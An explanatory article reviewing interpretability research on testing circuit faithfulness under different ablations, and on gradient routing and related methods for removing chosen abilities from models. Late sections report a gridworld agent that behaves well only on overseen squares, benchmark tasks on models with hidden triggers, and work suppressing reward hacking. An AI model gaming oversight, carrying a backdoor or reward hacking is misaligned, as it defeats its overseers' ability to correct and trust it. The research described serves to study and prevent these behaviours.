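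The scores of two other circuits depended on how they were tested. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer model without MLP layers. When Miller and colleagues overwrote edges, it did much better with averages than with swapped-in values, and it scored badly when they let it act only at the token positions its discoverers had specified. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With swapped-in values it got 0% right, worse than guessing, because the altered prompt always named a player of a different sport, which added a signal for the wrong answer. Its discoverers were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so Miller and colleagues don't count this against them.

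### Is there one true circuit?

Miller and colleagues argue that several of the choices have no right answer. They support this using models whose workings they already knew, built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the parameters of a tiny transformer, with no training.

One Tracr model computes, at each point in a string of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. An edge runs from the model's input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses that edge only to get each letter's position. Is the edge part of the circuit?

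If the researcher replaces the edge's activation with one from another string, nothing changes, because the third letter is third in every string. By this test, the edge isn't needed. If the researcher replaces the activation with zeros, the head loses the positions and the model fails, so the edge is needed. The program is the same in both cases. Whether the edge is needed depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task, and the researcher's choice of ablation implicitly decides that.

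This affected research on finding circuits automatically. Conmy and colleagues (2023) had tested three discovery methods on two Tracr models, and all three seemed to miss part of the true circuit. But the methods used swapped-in values, or approximations to them, while the "true" circuit was defined using zeros. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to match the methods. They also changed two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly.

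The same ambiguity arises with GPT-2, which has no source code to settle it. Researchers can use zeros if they want the circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next, or averages if they take that for granted and want to know how the model chooses between the names.

Researchers should therefore describe their test exactly, say what task they expect the circuit to do, overwrite edges when testing a circuit defined by edges, and check the worst cases as well as the average. A high score under a well-described test is still evidence that the circuit handles the information that differs between the test prompts, when the rest of the model receives the particular values used in the test. That is a narrower claim than "this is how GPT-2 finds the indirect object".

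### AutoCircuit

Miller and colleagues released their software, AutoCircuit, so that others could try many versions of a test cheaply. Miller explains in *How To Do Patching Fast* that it relies on the way components add their outputs together. To overwrite any set of edges, the program only has to correct what each component receives:

new input to j = old input to j + Σᵢ mᵢⱼ (ãᵢ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is what component i has just computed, ãᵢ is its replacement, and mᵢⱼ is 1 for an edge to overwrite and 0 for an edge to keep. A graphics processor can do this for all the edges in one run of the model. Miller credits the method to Li and colleagues (2023).

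On a two-layer model, AutoCircuit ran a standard discovery algorithm much faster than the algorithm's official software. Miller notes that this wasn't a fair measure of the method alone, because AutoCircuit has other optimisations too. The m values can also be fractions, so a researcher can find a circuit by adjusting them gradually, much as training adjusts parameters.

### A standard test, and its limits

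Sharkey and colleagues, including Miller, soon took up the criticism in a survey of the field's open problems. They draw on the 2024 paper when they discuss how faithfulness varies between prompts and with the type of ablation. Apollo Research compiled the survey from the co-authors' perspectives, and its announcement, *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, says the views are not necessarily those of any one author, so the whole survey shouldn't be read as Miller's opinion.

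The most direct response is a shared benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, cite Miller and colleagues for the point that the altered prompt largely defines the task. They therefore pair every prompt with fixed altered versions, and everyone who submits a circuit gets the same test with swapped-in values. They also test circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges upwards, so that nobody can pick a flattering size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction k of the edges, the two scores are

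CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the whole model, and zero is the best score. Earlier researchers had often mixed up the goals of finding these two kinds of circuit.

The difference is large in practice. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. The best CPR for the indirect object task in GPT-2 was 2.43, so the circuits, averaged over sizes, favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. That is a poor result for an explanation of GPT-2, for the reason Miller and colleagues gave about scores above 100%. CMD is the relevant score, and the best entrants' CMD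 for this task was 0.02, which only equalled the best result that Mueller and colleagues had already reported. One team partly addressed the problem of variation by filtering out edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others.

The benchmark makes comparisons between methods fair by testing them all with one ablation, so it can't show whether the same methods would score best under another. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest they might not. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, one discovery method scored a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with swapped-in values and 0.29 when it searched with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first search is more like the final test. Each method also gets a single number for each model and task, which doesn't show how it does on the worst prompts.

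Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the worse of two circuits can get the better faithfulness score even when the ablation stays fixed. They compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same discovery method, and checked how often each circuit gave the whole model's answer on new prompts (or, for one task, a correct answer). In four language-model tasks, the circuit that did worse on this check had the better faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the discovery method. In those pairs, it did worse by an average of only about 1 to 2 percentage points.

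The loss from choosing circuits by score was much larger when Geng and colleagues changed the replacement value. For a set of edited circuits that compare years, choosing by score gave the worse circuit in 4.4 per cent of pairs with swapped-in values and 53.4 per cent with zeros. With zeros, the wrong choices lost 25.5 points on average. Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the artificial inputs that a circuit receives from the ablated parts. For 100 persistent mistakes, they tried restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of them, they found a restoration after which the better circuit scored better, including on new prompts.

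This is good evidence that the replacement values cause many of the mistakes. But the performance that Geng and colleagues treat as correct was also measured with replacement values. Running a circuit always requires putting something in place of the rest of the model, so there is no neutral test, and some of the disagreement seen when using zeros is a difference between two choices of replacement values.

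### Faithful, but to what?

A circuit can also pass a faithfulness test without explaining much. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different but were largely interchangeable, so a researcher who found only one could not justify calling it *the* circuit.

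Makou and colleagues also found that keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But on the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues had found that keeping only the selected edges gave the higher score. Readers therefore can't correct for the choice by subtracting a fixed amount from the result.

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks and five models. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Much of what a circuit contained also depended on the method that found it. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of their combined components, while the first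 method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

Removing a circuit is also hard to interpret as a test, because other components can take over. GPT-2 has backup heads that start doing the indirect object task when the main heads stop. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ablating each group, and the backups scored 0.74 while the main heads scored only 0.14. When later components were also held fixed so that they couldn't compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The paper proposes judging a circuit both by its faithfulness and by how much more its removal hurts that task than other tasks on average.

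Some researchers now follow the 2024 advice on reporting. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) checks how much its result depends on the replacement values, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports scores above 100% without trimming them. But there is still no common test outside the benchmark. Li and Subramani mainly used zeros as replacement values, though they confirmed their conclusions with averages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages over a dataset. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* uses averages over all the text used in pretraining, which is a harder test because the circuit can no longer rely on whatever the task's prompts have in common.

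Researchers check the worst cases less often. A 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Makou and colleagues, found that the indirect object circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs. For now, a researcher can reasonably trust a circuit that holds up under several ablations, on individual prompts and against circuits for other tasks, but a single high percentage is not enough.

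### Searching for inputs instead

Miller later worked on a different way of studying what a model's internal features do, as fifth of six authors on *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025). *ContextBench* tests methods that rewrite a passage so that it strongly activates a chosen feature or brings out a chosen behaviour. The benchmark has 715 tasks: 205 on internal features, 500 on short stories whose next word has to change, and 10 on models trained to behave abnormally when a hidden trigger appears. The safety purpose is to find the situations in which a model misbehaves before its developer releases it. ML Anthology lists the paper under the 2026 ICLR conference.

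This avoids one difficulty with ablation, since the model computes all its own activations from a real input, but it is hard to get text that a person might write. In one story, economists were assessing a politician's healthcare plan, and the method had to make the model more likely to call the plan "rash" than "sound". It produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which worked by using the medical meaning of "rash". Graham and colleagues developed two variants that use other language models to keep the text natural, and these balanced natural wording and a strong effect better.

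## What is gradient routing, and can it remove a chosen ability from a model?

In gradient routing, the developer decides before training which part of the network will learn from which data. If everything a model learns about viruses ends up in one known region, deleting that region should remove the abilities that depend on that knowledge. Researchers who study circuits instead search a finished model for the part that does a task, and they can rarely be sure they have found it.

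*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method. Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Evžen Wybitul and Miller, who worked together through MATS, were core contributors, and Alexander Matt Turner was the fifth author. The five also credit Edmund Mills, who had earlier written methods for controlling how a network represents handwritten digits.

### Blocking the learning signal

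Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, such as a language model's cross-entropy loss, which gets higher as the output gets worse. After each example, the computer works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves each parameter w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

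The computer finds these gradients by working backwards from the loss to the input, passing a signal from each component to the ones that fed it. In gradient routing, each training example comes with a mask, a set of weights that multiply this signal on its way back. If R(v) is the signal that reaches component v, then

R(v) = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ × R(u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every component u that takes input directly from v. The derivative ∂u/∂v measures how strongly v affects u, and αᵥᵤ is the mask weight on that connection for this example. The signal starts at 1 at the loss. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the signal, a fraction weakens it, and a negative number reverses it. The forward computation doesn't change, so the whole network still contributes to the output, but only the chosen parts learn from the result.

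Suppose a network has two units. Each multiplies the input by its own weight, and the network adds the results. The input is 1 and both weights are 0.5, so the output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for each weight is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would raise both weights to 0.7. If the developer routes the example to the second unit, only that unit's weight rises to 0.7, and the first stays at 0.5.

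Now a similar example arrives without a label, so nothing blocks the signal. The output is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, and the gradient is 2 × (1.2 − 2) = −1.6. The first unit therefore gets a weaker push than it would have got before, 1.6 instead of 2, because the second unit has already reduced the error. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that a region trained on a few labelled examples develops features that also help with related examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

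Absorption is incomplete here because the first unit still learns something. If routed and unlabelled examples keep alternating, its weight settles at about 0.81. Ordinary training would take it to 1, and routing every example would leave it at 0.5. Data filtering would do worse, because discarding the labelled examples and training on the unlabelled ones would take both weights to 1 and produce a network that matches the target exactly.

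### Digits and California

The first experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. Cloud and colleagues trained one with a 32-number code on handwritten digits, routing the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the 5–9 half alone. Its average error was 0.08 on 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4, where it produced almost the same blur each time.

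Routing achieved this only when combined with a heavy penalty that pushed the numbers in the code towards zero. With routing but no penalties, the new decoder was equally bad at both groups of digits, and with penalties but no routing it was equally good at both. Handwritten digits share many strokes, so little pushes a network to represent them separately. A similar experiment on photographs also produced a split, but the network became noticeably less accurate at classifying them.

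The team next tested gradient routing on a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", they blocked the learning signal to all but one entry in the running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the word most closely aligned with that entry was "California", followed closely by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the team had routed. Changing that number while the model was writing also made it bring up California in four of five samples.

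This is suggestive evidence for absorption, because labelling one word brought related words into the same place. But the team had to delete the chosen region to find out whether the rest of the model had the same knowledge.

### Deleting trees and viruses

Many unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it performs badly on a subject. This is easy to do, but a little further training on the subject undoes most of the effect. Robust unlearning, which is much harder, means removing an ability so that such training doesn't bring it back.

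Cloud and colleagues call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to make the model unlearn the stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which were a fifth of the total.

1. **Expand.** They added 64 neurons to the MLP layer in each of the first five layers of the model.
2. **Route.** They trained the model from scratch on all the stories. For words typical of tree stories, they directed learning to the new neurons. "Tree" got the strongest routing, "bird" a weaker version, and words common everywhere almost none. At full strength the mask weight for the original neurons was −0.75, which trained them away from predicting the word.
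3. **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons, then briefly retrained the model on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

To simulate imperfect labelling, the team hid the labels on some tree stories and treated those as ordinary ones. They then tried to restore the ability by retraining on 64 tree stories. Expand, Route, Ablate removed more of the ability than any alternative, including data filtering, whenever some labels were missing. This held both before and after retraining. When every label was present, filtering was the most robust, which is to be expected because a perfectly filtered model has never trained on a tree story.

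DEMix, one of the alternatives, gives each kind of data its own module and switches on only one at a time. When labels were incomplete, deleting its tree module didn't remove the ability at all, as the absorption hypothesis predicts. That module was off whenever an unlabelled tree story came up, so it couldn't reduce the error, and the other module had to learn about trees.

The main drawback was that the model did worse on ordinary stories, and this damage grew with the amount of routed data. Asked to continue a story about a kind girl named Lily, the ablated model wrote that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing noun may well have been "tree", but other sentences broke down in ways that are harder to explain. After correcting for this general damage, the team found that with full labels their method resisted retraining only about as well as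 representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a conventional method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the target text. Using both together worked better than either alone.

For a more realistic test, the team trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "COVID" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the whole model, raising loss by 1.687 on the virology text and 1.939 on ordinary web text. The team then retrained the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and on two virology documents for 20, which left loss 0.182 above its original level on virology but only 0.032 above it on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the virology measurement hardly changed the increase (0.171), so the model hadn't merely stopped predicting those words.

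The comparison between 0.182 and 0.032 is somewhat unfair because the model had about 4,000 passages of ordinary text from which to recover its general ability, but only two virology documents, repeated, from which to recover its virology ability. When a reader pointed this out, the team retrained the model on its original mixture of data instead. Ordinary loss returned almost to its old level, while virology loss stayed about 0.1 above its own, so the effect was smaller but still real. These results don't measure whether the model could still help somebody do dangerous biology.

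### An agent that knows when it is being watched

In the last experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The team wanted it to go to the diamond, but the training program could detect which of the two the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there. An agent trained in the obvious way, with a penalty for each ghost the program detected, avoided ghosts under oversight and walked to nearby ghosts otherwise.

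The team instead rewarded the agent for reaching either square and gave it two modules, one for each square. When the program could identify the square, it routed the learning signal to the matching module. After training, the team switched off the ghost module. With 5 per cent of squares under oversight, the agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

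The baseline may have been too weak, though. *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight* reports that the obvious method does as well as gradient routing if training stops before the agent learns to exploit the gaps. This removes much of gradient routing's advantage in this toy problem, though knowing when to stop could be difficult in a more realistic one. Cloud and colleagues themselves call the setting simplistic and narrow, and warn that switching off a module won't generally leave an agent that behaves coherently.

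They also say that results depend heavily on which data to route, where to send it and what mask weights to use, which makes it hard to balance removal against general performance. Another limit they state is that the language experiments routed individual tokens without regard to context, although a word like "cell" can refer to a prison cell or a battery as well as a cell in virology.

### Selective gradient masking

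The most direct successor to gradient routing is selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues published in *Beyond Data Filtering* in December 2025. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler worked on it, but Miller was not an author.

The 2024 method blocks the signal at a layer's activations, so earlier components that depend on that signal lose it too. It also lets the target data change some parameters that remain after the deletion. In SGTM, the computer calculates all the gradients normally and only then sets some of them to zero. The developer reserves a small part of every layer, in the main experiments one of 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons, and treats the data in three ways:

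| Training data | Forward computation | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole model | Reserved part only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole model | All |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Reserved part switched off | Everything else |

The last row trains the model to manage without the part that the developer will later delete.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than the 2024 method and did less damage to English, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled. It also removed more Spanish than filtering whenever any labels were missing, but left the model with worse English. When 20 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model was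 about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of that amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They also tested absorption more directly by measuring how much each example would change each part of a trained model without masking. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved part. But both languages changed the rest of the model by similar amounts, so the size of the updates doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

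The harder test was to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier supplied the labels, and plenty of biology presumably remained in articles on medicine or chemistry. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as the share of an ordinary training run that the model had in effect lost:

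| Method | Biology (high is good) | Related sciences (low is good) | General knowledge (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative scores because the filtered models used the saved computing to train on more general text. The paper puts SGTM's general penalty at 6 per cent. The 2024 method had a far larger penalty in the same test, and its model ended roughly where the weakly filtered model had been after a fifth of its training.

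To test for relearning, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched an unfiltered model on biology. The RMU model took 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 350 each. Some of SGTM's resistance came from the model being slightly worse overall. It took about as long to relearn as weakly filtered models whose training was stopped early to match its general ability. SGTM therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering does. Its advantage is that it works better when labels are missing and keeps more of the neighbouring sciences than a strict filter.

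A developer might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users. The standard version of SGTM is bad for this because its model had already lost 85 per cent of an ordinary run's progress on biology before the deletion. A looser version lost 30 per cent before the deletion and 88 per cent after it.

### Larger models in 2026

The largest test so far was designed for this use. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Cloud is the only author of the 2024 paper who is also an author of this one. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model, and the developer can switch each subject's modules on or off after training. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language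 Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code), one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

In an 800-million-parameter model, deleting modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data, and the removed abilities were about equally hard to restore by retraining. Roland and colleagues then trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, seven times the size of the largest in the 2024 paper, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. They ran the 2-billion and 5-billion sizes only once each, and the attacker they tested against had only about half a million tokens of text on the removed subject.

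As model size increased, performance on a removed subject fell further behind an unrestricted model's. Roland and colleagues caution in a blog post about the work that this is a relative measure. In absolute terms, bigger models are still better at removed subjects than smaller ones. The absolute level probably matters more to somebody worried about misuse.

When all the labels were correct, GRAM did about as well as a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. GRAM did better when the team hid half the labels. After removal, the GRAM model predicted the sensitive text as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through training. The figure was 85 per cent for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM also worked better with several modules switched on at once.

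The case for gradient routing therefore rests largely on how it handles missing labels, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that filtering can also withstand noisy labels, given enough training compute. In the tree, Spanish and GRAM experiments, the team hid labels at random, so the labelled examples resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual material, which a module trained on typical examples may not absorb as well. The Wikipedia test is the best evidence on this, since its labels came from a real classifier, but it used a small model.

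Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object that reserving a region for each source of data becomes impractical with millions of sources. They instead assigned each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000 in each layer. In a model with a billion parameters, switching off an article's combination removed facts found only in that article and left facts that other articles also contained, much as retraining without the article would. This method is better suited to deleting one document than to removing a subject such as virology, which many documents cover.

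*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to remove reward hacking without labelled examples of it. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. The method used a set of extra parameters, prepared in advance to attract that kind of learning, and suppressed about 63 per cent of the reward hacking. Earlier methods that used labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

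No frontier developer is known to use gradient routing in a released model. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has yet tested how well the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Some dangerous knowledge may also be inseparable from useful knowledge. A model that understands biology well enough to help design a vaccine may be able to work out much of what the developer deleted.
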